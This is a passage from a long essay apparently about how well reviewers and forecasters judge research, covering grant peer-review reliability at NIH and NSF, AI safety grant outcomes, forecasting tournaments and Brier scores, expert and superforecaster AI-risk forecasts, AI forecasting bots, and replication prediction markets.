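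The weaker claim is that irrelevant details sway philosophers less easily. The evidence against this is more direct, though mixed. Earlier work reported that philosophers judged an act differently depending on whether they or someone else performed it, but Horvath notes that a later, larger experiment failed to reproduce this bias. In that experiment, Horvath and Alex Wiegmann tested expert ethicists for five biases. The ethicists showed some of them, but in some cases had a slight advantage over laypeople.

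Other philosophers, including Max Deutsch and Herman Cappelen, reject the debate's premise that philosophers rest their case on intuitions. They maintain that philosophers give arguments for their verdicts. If they are right, a philosopher's skill lies in analysing arguments, and experiments on quick reactions to cases don't measure it. Schwitzgebel and Cushman themselves cite evidence of such skill. In one earlier study, philosophy graduate students were much better than schoolteachers and other groups at evaluating arguments and evidence. In another, philosophers did unusually well on maths problems whose intuitive answer is wrong.

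But someone has to judge whether an argument's premises are plausible. In the 2012 study, the order of the cases also affected which general moral principles philosophers accepted afterwards. One was the doctrine of double effect, which says that it is worse to use someone's death as a means of saving others than to cause it as a side effect. The second study did not reproduce that result, with 59 percent accepting the doctrine after one order and 62 percent after the other. It did find that the choice of example affected answers about another principle. Some philosophers read about pushing the bystander by hand and others about dropping him through a trapdoor. Later, 22 percent of the first group and 32 percent of the second said that harming someone in a direct, personal way was morally better than doing so impersonally. If a philosopher used such a principle as a premise, a colleague could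 check every step of the argument without noticing that the philosopher's acceptance of the premise depended on which example they had read.

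## Whether grant panel scores predict what the research achieves

Grant panels, like people choosing between research directions, have to forecast what the research will achieve. Unlike a philosopher's verdict on an imagined case, these forecasts can later be checked against some evidence, because funded researchers publish results that others use or ignore.

### Agreement among grant reviewers

In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon tested how far decisions at the US National Science Foundation depended on who happened to review a proposal. They sent 150 proposals in chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics to new reviewers, about four for each. The foundation had funded half of these proposals. If the new average scores had decided which half to fund, a quarter of the decisions would have changed. They concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half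 on the proposal and its author and half on luck.

Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought this too dramatic. The two sets of average scores had correlations of 0.60 to 0.66, and counting reversals added no further information. He was right about the arithmetic, since normally distributed scores with a correlation of 0.63 would put about 28 percent of proposals in the top half of one set and the bottom half of the other. By the Spearman–Brown formula, single reviews correlated at about 0.3, close to the average for journals. Cole, in *Consensus and the reliability of peer-review evaluations*, later attributed the low agreement to a lack of consensus at the frontier of every science, not to biased reviewers.

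Graves, Barnett and Clarke (2011), in *Funding grant proposals for scientific research*, obtained panel members' scores for 2,705 proposals to Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council, which funded 23 percent of them. They simulated slightly different panels by drawing at random from each panel's scores, so that some members counted twice and others not at all. Across these simulated panels, 9 percent of proposals always won funding, 61 percent never did and 29 percent sometimes did. The 29 percent includes any proposal for which even one simulated panel reversed the decision. But the real panel members had discussed the proposals before scoring them, and Graves and colleagues expected two separate panels to differ more than their simulated ones.

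In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers grade 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, using the NIH's own procedure. They found no agreement among reviewers, with an estimated intraclass correlation of zero and a confidence interval reaching 0.14. Reviewers also had no common way of turning a proposal's strengths and weaknesses into a score.

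Discussion increased agreement among reviewers only within a panel. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was 0.08 among individual reviewers and rose to 0.67 within panels after discussion, but it was −0.05 between panels.

A larger experiment found slightly more agreement. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01*, analysed reviews of 48 NIH proposals by 412 scientists, with about 26 reviews per proposal. The average of three reviews had a reliability of 0.2, and it would take 12 reviews to reach 0.5. Reviewers agreed most about the quality of the investigator, perhaps because they could count past grants and publications. Forscher and colleagues point out that counting these makes reviewers agree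 even if it doesn't identify good science.

### When reviewers see only strong proposals

NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications in Pier and colleagues' study, some after revision. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, argue that low agreement about such a select group doesn't show that reviewers grade arbitrarily. They analysed reviewers' first scores for 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality. The intraclass correlation was 0.34 for single reviews and 0.61 for the average of three. When they kept only the top 70 percent of applications, their estimate for single reviews fell almost to zero.

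The intraclass correlation is lower when proposals vary less in quality. Suppose, for example, that proposal quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1, and each reviewer's error has a variance of 2. New reviewers then grade either all the proposals or only the top 18 percent, roughly the share from which Pier and colleagues' applications came.

| Proposals that new reviewers grade | Variance in quality | Reliability of one new review |
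|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Top 18 percent, chosen by three earlier reviews | 0.53 | 0.21 |
| Top 18 percent, chosen by true quality | 0.21 | 0.09 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row, but they agree least when the first selection was perfect.

The near-zero estimate for the top 70 percent exaggerates the effect, because Erosheva and colleagues used the same scores to select that group and to measure agreement within it. In the example, reusing the scores this way gives an apparent reliability of about 0.07, whereas new reviewers of the same proposals would have a reliability of about 0.26.

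Restricted range could explain much of Pier and colleagues' result if NIH had selected accurately. It explains less of Forscher and colleagues' result. Half of their proposals were early versions that NIH had turned down, some with poor scores, yet the reliability of a single review was only about 0.08. But these proposals all won funding after revision, so they were probably better than the average submission.

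Even if the objection is right, it does little to help a funder that can afford only a few of its strong proposals. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports that pairs of reviewers agreed 81 to 82 percent of the time on whether a poor application deserved funding, but only 33 to 35 percent of the time on the best applications.

### Scores and later results

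Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) linked panel scores to results for 137,215 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. NIH converts each application's score into a percentile, where lower is better, and generally funds applications in that order until the money runs out. Li and Agha counted the papers that acknowledged each grant within five years, the citations those papers received, and the patents that built on them.

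A panel could appear perceptive just by favouring well-known applicants, whose papers attract citations anyway. Li and Agha therefore compared grants from the same field and year whose applicants had similar publication records, past grants, experience and institutions. A percentile score about 10 points worse was still associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer papers and 14 percent fewer patents. Without the adjustment for applicants, the gap in citations was about 20 percent. So the scores mostly predicted differences that a reader could not have worked out from the applicants' CVs.

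Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds grants with worse scores. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1 percent of the variation in citations. A grant with more citations than the median had a better score than a grant with fewer than the median only about 54 percent of the time. Of the 1,987 grants with the best possible percentile score, zero, 17 percent produced no citations.

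Both analyses can be right, because scores can help predict how a large group of grants will perform and still be almost useless for predicting how one will. In Fang and colleagues' data, a score 10 points better was associated with about 96 more citations, roughly a third of the 291 that the average grant in the full set received. But the standard deviation was 574, so other differences between individual grants can easily outweigh that advantage. An agency that funds thousands of projects therefore benefits from following the scores, but they are of little help to an official choosing between two good applications.

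The two analyses also covered different ranges of scores. Dropping the worse scores lowers a correlation, just as it lowers agreement, though Fang and colleagues can reply that funders now make their choices within the range they studied. Both analyses found that grants with the very best scores did better. In Fang and colleagues' analysis, grants at a percentile of 2 or better received significantly more citations than the rest. Li and Agha estimated that grants near the zero percentile produced 0.05 more papers among the most cited 0.1 percent than grants near the 10th percentile. That difference is about equal to the average number of such papers per grant.

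Smaller studies have often found no correlation between scores and later results. In *Factors influencing the scientific performance of Momentum grant holders*, reviewers' scores had almost no correlation with the later publications of 117 research groups. But scores that explain 1 percent of the variation in results have a correlation with them of only about 0.09, which a study of 117 groups would usually miss. An earlier study of 1,492 grants from NIH's heart, lung and blood institute, cited by Fang and colleagues, also found no correlation, and its size makes that finding harder to dismiss. Guthrie and colleagues, quoted in *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, judged peer review "at best, a weak predictor of future research performance".

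### What the outcome data leave out

Citations are a disputed criterion. *Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* rejects them as a test of NIH panels, partly because applicants may improve a project after the panel has scored it, and partly because citations alone are a poor measure of scientific impact. Li and Agha's result for patents helps a little, because private firms hold most of the patents that cite NIH-funded papers, and they presumably care more about whether a finding is useful than about who made it. But commercial usefulness is only one part of what makes research valuable.

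The lack of data on rejected applications is a bigger gap. Li and Agha left these applications out because a grant itself helps people produce papers. Other researchers have trouble getting the data at all. Erosheva and colleagues note that US agencies have used exemptions to the Freedom of Information Act to withhold it. Applicants also drop between a third and a half of rejected projects, which then never produce a result. Selective feedback is therefore a problem for whole funding systems as well as for individual funders.

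Yang Wang, Benjamin Jones and Dashun Wang (2019) followed applicants instead of their projects, comparing junior scientists who narrowly missed an NIH grant with others who narrowly won one. More of the unsuccessful group left the NIH system, but those who stayed wrote more highly cited papers on average than the narrow winners. This suggests that panels had little ability to separate applicants right at the cutoff, but it doesn't show how well they judged applicants further from it.

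About 1 percent of the grants in Li and Agha's data had percentile scores worse than 50, but NIH had funded them anyway. These grants did better than expected from their scores, so officials may have spotted promise that the panels missed. The group is too small and unusual to show how many good applications NIH turned down.

### Whether panels penalise novelty

Scientists often complain that panels prefer safe projects. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, studied this in a real competition for research on an endocrine-related disease at a US medical school. They randomly assigned 15 of the 150 proposals to each of 142 evaluators, who did not know who wrote them. They measured a proposal's novelty by how many of its keyword pairs had not appeared together in earlier medical literature.

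Scores rose with novelty up to a point, then fell for the most novel fifth of proposals. The evidence for this penalty is weaker than the random assignment might suggest. Nobody can randomly assign novelty to a proposal, so Boudreau and colleagues had to adjust for the topic, the applicant's record and features such as the number of figures. Without these adjustments, the estimated penalty was about a tenth as large and too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers also could not rule out that the most novel proposals really were less promising.

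Random assignment gives good evidence for the study's other finding, that evaluators were harsher on proposals close to their own research. The closest evaluators scored proposals about one point lower on a ten-point scale than the most distant ones did. This may be because specialists notice more faults. If the organisers had used only the closest experts, the average proposal would have moved 32 places in the ranking of 150. Without results from the projects, we can't tell which ranking was better.

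In Li and Agha's data, the best-scored grants produced the most top-cited papers, which is evidence that panels can recognise influential research. But a panel could pick the most influential of the conventional projects and still reject the most novel ones, and a study of only funded grants would not show this.

### Grants for AI safety research

Funders of AI safety research have much less evidence about their own choices. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) reviewed the outcomes of 23 grants from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports AI safety along with other work. By then, the grantees had had at least two years to produce something.

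| Outcome, in Sempere's judgment | Grants | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | 22% |
| As successful as expected | 5 | 18% |
| Less successful than hoped | 3 | 10% |
| Not successful | 3 | 13% |
| Very little information | 6 | 36% |

These are one person's opinions, based mostly on brief web searches, and some grantees who seemed to have produced nothing turned out to have unpublished work. The grants also varied widely, from videos about AI alignment to a community centre in Moscow. Grantees who had already done similar work did better, although experienced people may leave more traces online.

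Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done something similar, and published follow-ups of AI safety grants still seem to be rare. Sempere's follow-up did not compare outcomes with the scores the fund's managers had given, or with what became of rejected applications. It therefore shows roughly how often grants worked out, but provides little evidence on whether the managers chose well.

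Even a much more careful study might not settle that question. The fund's report by Bergal, Zhang and colleagues covers 327 grants paid out between January 2022 and April 2023. If the managers had scored all of them, and the scores predicted results as well as NIH's do among its top fifth of applications, the expected correlation would be only about 1.6 standard errors from zero. The fund would need roughly 1,000 grants for an 80 percent chance of detecting that correlation. It would also need a measure of success that people accepted. Citations would show that other researchers found a piece of alignment work interesting, but not that it makes AI systems safer.

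The fund has one advantage over NIH, which is that it less often has to turn down strong applications in favour of slightly stronger ones. It accepted 37 percent of applications, while NIH funded only 14 percent in 2013. If the fund's managers judge as medical reviewers do, they can be fairly confident when they reject clearly weak work, but they have much less reason to trust their ranking of the good applications. Fang and colleagues suggest that NIH could choose among its good applications by lottery.

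## Forecasting tournaments and the effect of keeping score

In a forecasting tournament, entrants commit to probabilities on questions that events will settle by a fixed date, such as whether a prime minister will leave office before January. A scoring rule then compares those probabilities with what happened. By contrast, when a grant panel gives a proposal a 2, its members haven't said what they expect to happen, so no single result can prove them wrong. In *Forecasting Tournaments*, Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) describe tournaments as a level playing field for finding out which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate, and on which topics.

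### The Brier score

The usual scoring rule is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each possible outcome, take the probability the forecaster gave and subtract 1 if that outcome happened or 0 if it didn't. Then square the differences and add them up:

Brier score = Σ (probability given − result)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Suppose someone says an event is 90 percent likely, and so 10 percent likely not to happen. If it happens, the score is (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)², or 0.02. If it doesn't, the score is (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)², or 1.62. Answering 50 percent to a yes-or-no question always scores 0.5. (Some tournaments count only one of the two outcomes, which halves all these numbers.)

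Forecasters get the best expected score, which is the lowest, by reporting what they believe. Someone who thinks an event is 70 percent likely and says so has an expected score of 0.42. Exaggerating to 90 percent raises it to 0.50, and claiming certainty raises it to 0.60. A reviewer who grades on a scale from 1 to 5 has no such incentive to be honest about doubt.

The score rewards calibration and resolution. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, events given a probability of 80 percent happen about 80 percent of the time. Resolution is the ability to separate events that will happen from those that won't. Suppose half of 100 events happen. One forecaster gives every event a 50 percent chance and scores 0.50. Another gives 80 percent to 50 events, of which 40 happen, and 20 percent to the rest, of which 10 happen. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second has better resolution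 and so gets a better score of 0.32.

### Political experts over two decades

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the 1980s and published the results in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*. He recruited 284 people who earned their living by commenting or giving advice on politics and economics, and they made more than 80,000 forecasts. Most questions offered three possible futures, such as a country's economic growth staying about the same, speeding up or slowing down.

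On average, the experts did little better than someone who gave all three futures the same probability. Simple rules, such as assuming that recent trends would continue, did better. The experts were no more accurate in their own specialties than well-informed people from other fields, and their accuracy fell towards chance on questions three to five years ahead. The experts journalists consulted most were, if anything, less accurate than the rest, which is another reason to distrust reputation.

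But some experts consistently forecast better than others, and their style of thinking predicted their accuracy better than their politics or qualifications did. Tetlock borrowed Isaiah Berlin's names for two types of thinker. "Hedgehogs" explain events with one big idea, while "foxes" draw on many ideas, doubt all of them and change their minds more readily. Foxes were better calibrated. Hedgehogs did worst on long-range questions in their own field, where they presumably had the most material for building a confident story. Tetlock measured these habits with a questionnaire, so the study can't show that teaching a hedgehog to think like a fox would help.

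### The Good Judgment Project

IARPA, a US agency that funds research for the intelligence services, ran a larger test from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to produce the most accurate forecasts of world events. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led one of them, the Good Judgment Project, and ran experiments on their own volunteers during the contest. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years, which covered 199 questions.

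The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to get training or not, and to work alone or in teams. The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. After the first year, the researchers named the 60 most accurate people, about the top 2 percent, superforecasters and put them into five elite teams. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year for questions that stayed open for at least a month.

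| Forecasters | Question's first week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| In teams, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| In teams, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

In the middle two weeks, training lowered the error of people working alone by about 8 percent, and teamwork lowered the error of untrained people by about 18 percent. Superforecasters had about a third less error than trained people in ordinary teams. They were as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last week, when much of the uncertainty had usually gone.

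The top 60's scores didn't fall back towards the average in the second year, as would be expected if they had only been lucky in the first. *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports this result two years in a row. The size of their lead is harder to interpret, because superforecasters weren't assigned at random, and once chosen they had talented colleagues and a flattering title. They also revised their forecasts far more often, making 7.8 predictions per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. Selection, talented colleagues and effort probably all contributed to the lead.

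*The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness each correlated with accuracy among 743 of the participants. The result for open-mindedness agrees with Tetlock's earlier finding about foxes.

The project then used an algorithm to combine individual forecasts. The algorithm gave some forecasters more weight than others, discounted old forecasts and pushed the average further from 50 percent. The last step makes sense when forecasters have different evidence. If several of them each arrive at 70 percent, their combined evidence supports a higher figure. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 7 to 3 into 49 to 9, or about 84 percent. Tetlock and Dan Gardner write in their 2015 book *Superforecasting* that the project's combined forecasts beat the official control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the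 second. Those figures include the gains from training, teams and selection as well as from the algorithm.

Even good forecasters sometimes scored very badly. One question asked whether a confrontation involving government forces would kill a civilian in the South or East China Sea before the end of 2011. The best forecasters began at about 20 percent, roughly the past rate of such events, and sensibly lowered their estimates as the weeks passed. In December a Chinese fisherman stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer to death. Trained teams averaged 1.44 on this question, worse than the 1.31 for untrained individuals, so anyone who judged the training by this result alone would have dropped it.

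### What the project showed about feedback

Kahneman and Klein put the validity of long-term political forecasting close to zero, and Tetlock's first study supports this. The Good Judgment Project found lasting differences in skill among people forecasting the same subject. The two results are compatible because the project's questions stayed open for an average of only 102 days. Polls, election dates and the habits of governments can be useful cues over a few months, even if they are useless for predicting the state of a country in ten years.

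Mellers and colleagues compare their forecasters to meteorologists and expert bridge players, who are also well calibrated and get clear, repeated feedback. The comparison is reasonable, but their experiment did not test the effect of feedback, because participants in every group could see their own Brier scores. Comparing the project with Tetlock's study can't isolate that effect either, because the two also differed in their questions, their volunteers and the effort required. Scores did allow the researchers to learn that a 45-minute course worked, find the best 60 people among thousands and check a year later that these people were still good. A funder or conference that never scores its reviewers can't do any of this.

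### Experts and superforecasters on AI catastrophe

The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tried similar methods on questions about human survival. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the participants were experts on the risks and superforecasters with good short-range records. Bridget Williams and the institute count 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Participants made forecasts alone and then in teams, and the organisers rewarded persuasive explanations as well as accuracy.

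The groups disagreed most sharply about AI. In the institute's full report, the median AI expert gave a 3 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the figures were 12 and 2.1 percent. These forecasts come from the end of the tournament. Participants had been able to read and answer each other's reasons for months, but neither group had moved far towards the other.

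Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger and colleagues tried harder to find out why in a smaller 2023 project, published as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They recruited 22 people, half worried about AI and half sceptical, and had them work through the dispute for eight weeks. This was an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together, as Kahneman and Klein did for their paper. The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent.

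The participants looked for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. They expected even the best ones to close only a small part of the gap. Much of the disagreement was about how the world works over longer periods, including how quickly AI could change society and how well people would respond. Both groups thought a very bad outcome from AI was fairly likely over the next thousand years. If two thoughtful groups' forecasts differ by a factor of more than a hundred after eight weeks of discussion, at least one group is badly wrong, but the exercise gives little indication which.

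### The first scored questions

By September 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers, and the institute scored the forecasts on them in *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Both groups had expected AI to progress much more slowly than it did. Three of the four AI questions were about language models' performance on tests of competition mathematics (MATH), general knowledge (MMLU) and understanding of long texts (QuALITY). The fourth was about when AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

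| Question | Probability superforecasters gave to what happened | Probability experts gave |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts' greater accuracy on these four questions does not show that their view of AI catastrophe is more credible too. The questions largely depend on one trend, the speed at which language models improved after 2022, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. Experts also expected faster progress than superforecasters did in climate technology, where they were further from the truth. The median expert predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, the median superforecaster predicted $4.50, and the real price was $7.50. Specialists may just tend to expect rapid progress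 in their own fields, which turned out to be right for AI.

Across all 38 questions, the groups were about equally accurate. Members of both did much better than the educated public, but individuals failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Tetlock's experts had lost to similar rules two decades earlier. The median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but even the median did not clearly beat extending the trend.

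The institute also checked whether short-run accuracy was correlated with forecasts of existential risk, and every correlation was close to zero. This was a weak test, with only 38 questions and participants of similar skill, but it was the result outsiders could have used to decide whose judgment to trust, and it favoured neither side.

### Tracking experts as AI improves

The institute now surveys a standing group of AI researchers, economists, policy specialists and superforecasters every month, along with members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the survey's purpose as recording what these groups believe about AI and why. Because the same people answer repeatedly, the institute can see whether events change their minds.

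Experts and superforecasters have moved slightly closer in their forecasts of AI's effect on society. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares forecasts from summer 2025 with forecasts made nine months later. Both groups predicted how much AI will affect society by 2040, using a ten-point scale on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which halved the gap between them. Superforecasters also expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with an 80 percent success rate by 2028, two years earlier than experts predicted. The scale measures social impact rather than danger, but nine months of watching AI improve seem to have changed superforecasters' views more than the arguments of 2022 did.

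Both groups still underestimated the pace of progress. In the same survey, the median forecast in each group was that by the end of 2026, the longest software task AI would complete at that success rate would be about three and a half hours. The evaluator METR measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed, in early May.

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares many such forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts somewhat less. Todd, a member of the panel, was more optimistic than most about FrontierMath, a hard mathematics test, and predicted a top score of 32 percent by the end of 2026. AI reached 94 percent by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve an unsolved problem as hard as the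 Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, was about 2054. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of the seven in September 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that top human and AI forecasters had that summer given a 5 percent chance of this happening during the year.

*AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, predicted faster AI progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that by early 2026 AI had moved at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace on quantitative measures, and they later raised this estimate to about 75 percent. The scenario was still closer than many forecasts that were too slow. Part of that may be luck. When a trend surprises nearly everyone, whoever made the boldest forecast in that direction will look perceptive, and only further questions on other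 subjects can show whether they were.

Some of the panel's questions are also scored against opinion. For artificial general intelligence, panelists forecast when more than half of the panel will agree that it exists. This gives a vague concept a definite test, but the test only measures agreement. Questions like this are also easy to misread, and the institute had to correct its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*, after readers noticed that it had misdescribed one.

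### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on short-range questions. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly sets a team of ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best AI bots. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a gap far too small to distinguish from luck (p = 0.935). They had led by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. When forecasters were compared individually, four of the ten professionals still beat every bot.

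Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points. In Metaculus's analysis of the spring tournament, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well and larger teams did worse, apparently because the weaker bots' forecasts diluted those of the better ones. Averaging works best when the judges are similarly skilled. Otherwise someone has to choose among them, which again requires a record of their past scores.

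A second comparison supports the same conclusion but is less certain. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the Forecasting Research Institute found several AI systems statistically level with superforecasters in July 2026. But it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so it had to estimate how they would do on newer questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the comparison in *Not So Fast* and says that AI has not matched superforecasters in the company's work for clients. It admits that its own evidence is a small sample.

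The bots' success matters for grading research because they could in principle forecast the results of thousands of proposals cheaply. But a funder needs a conditional forecast of what will happen if a project gets money, and ideally of how that differs from what would happen otherwise. Alexander reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones in the institute's tests about a year earlier, and that experts expect gradual improvement. The institute is also testing forecasts of cause and effect in a computer strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one decision and see both results. Selective feedback is so hard for funders to escape because they can't rerun a grant round with a different decision.

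### Questions that resolve late or never

*Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) lists as one hurdle that excellent forecasters are an imperfect fit for long-term questions. Their reputation rests on events months away. Some of their habits, such as starting from past frequencies and changing their minds in small steps, may also help over decades. But past frequencies offer little guidance on an event that has never happened, and the AI questions show that relying on them can fail within a few years when a field starts to move quickly.

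Rare events are also difficult to score. If AI hasn't caused human extinction by 2100, the expert who said 3 percent will get a Brier score of 0.0018 and the superforecaster who said 0.38 percent will get 0.00003, a difference too small to notice among scores on ordinary questions. With a hundred independent risks of this kind, the experts' figure would imply about three disasters and the superforecasters' figure fewer than one, so counting the disasters would begin to show which figure was more accurate. But extinction by 2100 is a single outcome, and nobody could score the forecasts if it happened.

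The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The results would be the first direct evidence on whether forecasters who are accurate over two or three years also tend to be accurate over eight.

For much of the work that alignment graders evaluate, the question that matters most still can't be scored. Graders can be scored on whether they correctly predict that two other laboratories will reproduce an honesty test within a year. But a funder cares whether the test makes AI systems safer, and no agreed event would settle that. A grader with an excellent record of predicting experimental results has shown that they understand experiments. That is a good reason to prefer them to a grader with no record, but it is only indirect evidence about their judgments of safety.

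## Predicting the results of studies before they are run

The most direct test of a grader's foresight is to ask for a prediction, run the study and compare the prediction with the result. Psychologists and economists have done this most often, because they repeat many published experiments to see whether they get the same results.

### Betting on replications

*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled forecasts for 103 published findings from four replication projects. The projects included Anna Dreber and colleagues' 2015 study of psychology experiments and Colin Camerer and colleagues' 2018 study of papers from *Science* and *Nature*. Researchers first answered a survey about how likely each finding was to replicate, then traded contracts in a prediction market. A contract paid one token if the finding replicated and nothing if it didn't, and the organisers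 later exchanged tokens for money. A price of 0.70 means that traders collectively put the chance of replication at roughly 70 percent.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Market right | Survey right | Always predicting the commoner outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber) | 40 | 38% | 70% | 58% | 63% |
| Economics | 18 | 61% | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology (Many Labs 2) | 24 | 46% | 75% | 67% | 54% |
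| *Science* and *Nature* (Camerer) | 21 | 62% | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All four | 103 | 49% | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The last column shows how often someone would be right if they knew which outcome was more common in a project and always predicted it. The market did no better than that in economics, and the survey did slightly worse in Dreber's project. The forecasters didn't know these rates and were too optimistic. The average market price implied that 63 percent of findings would replicate, but only 49 percent did. Still, the forecasters could tell stronger findings from weaker ones, since prices correlated with the outcomes at 0.58. They also had at least one valid cue, the p-value of the original result, which was related to whether it replicated.

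A much larger programme has since produced similar results. Tyner and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, repeated tests of 274 claims from 164 papers, and 55 percent of the claims held up. Human forecasts collected by two other teams were right 76 and 78 percent of the time, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Those figures use each method's best-performing measure, so they may slightly overstate accuracy. None of three automated methods was consistently effective. Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues (2026), in *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes*, also found that markets helped, but concluded that running the replication is much more informative.

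### Forecasting new experiments

Someone forecasting a new experiment has no published result to start from, as someone forecasting a replication does. DellaVigna and Pope (2018), in *Predicting Experimental Results*, asked academic experts and non-experts to predict how 15 different payments and psychological nudges would affect people's effort at a task. The experts' average forecast was close to the results and beat 96 percent of individual forecasts. An expert's citations, academic rank, field and experience of similar settings did not correlate with accuracy. Experts' numerical forecasts were more accurate than non-experts' on the whole, but experts were no better at ranking the treatments from least to most effective, and a funder choosing between proposals mainly needs a ranking.

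Expertise seems to matter much more in *Expertise and Prediction Accuracy* (Grewenig, Gruendler and colleagues, 2026), in which 127 economists and 6,200 German households predicted the results of an experiment on education policy. The households were far less accurate. The two studies are compatible if experts' advantage is mainly knowing how large effects tend to be. Someone who expects every treatment to at least double people's effort will make large numerical errors, but may still rank the treatments correctly.

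Experts also often overestimate effects. *Forecasting Social Science* (DellaVigna and Vivalt, 2025) studied 100 projects on a public forecasting platform, which had attracted 53,298 forecasts. In the 66 projects with results, forecasters overestimated effects on average, though their average forecast predicted well which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than other forecasters, but expertise in a study's field didn't improve accuracy. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) reports the same optimism about interventions and replication.

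More confident forecasters were less accurate on the platform, though they had been more accurate in DellaVigna and Pope's earlier experiment. Experts in the natural sciences were much better at recognising their limits in *SciPredict* (2026). They predicted only about 20 percent of experimental outcomes correctly, roughly level with AI models, which managed 14 to 26 percent. But they were right 80 percent of the time on the questions they considered most predictable, and 5 percent of the time on those they considered impossible to predict. A reviewer who can tell these cases apart could be useful even with a poor overall record, provided the reviewer may decline to give a score.

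### Guessing which AI idea will score higher

Predictions about AI research are easy to check because researchers score competing methods on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks. In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) took pairs of ideas with the same goal from conference papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked people and language models which idea had won on more benchmarks. The experiments had already happened, but the people and models saw only descriptions of the ideas.

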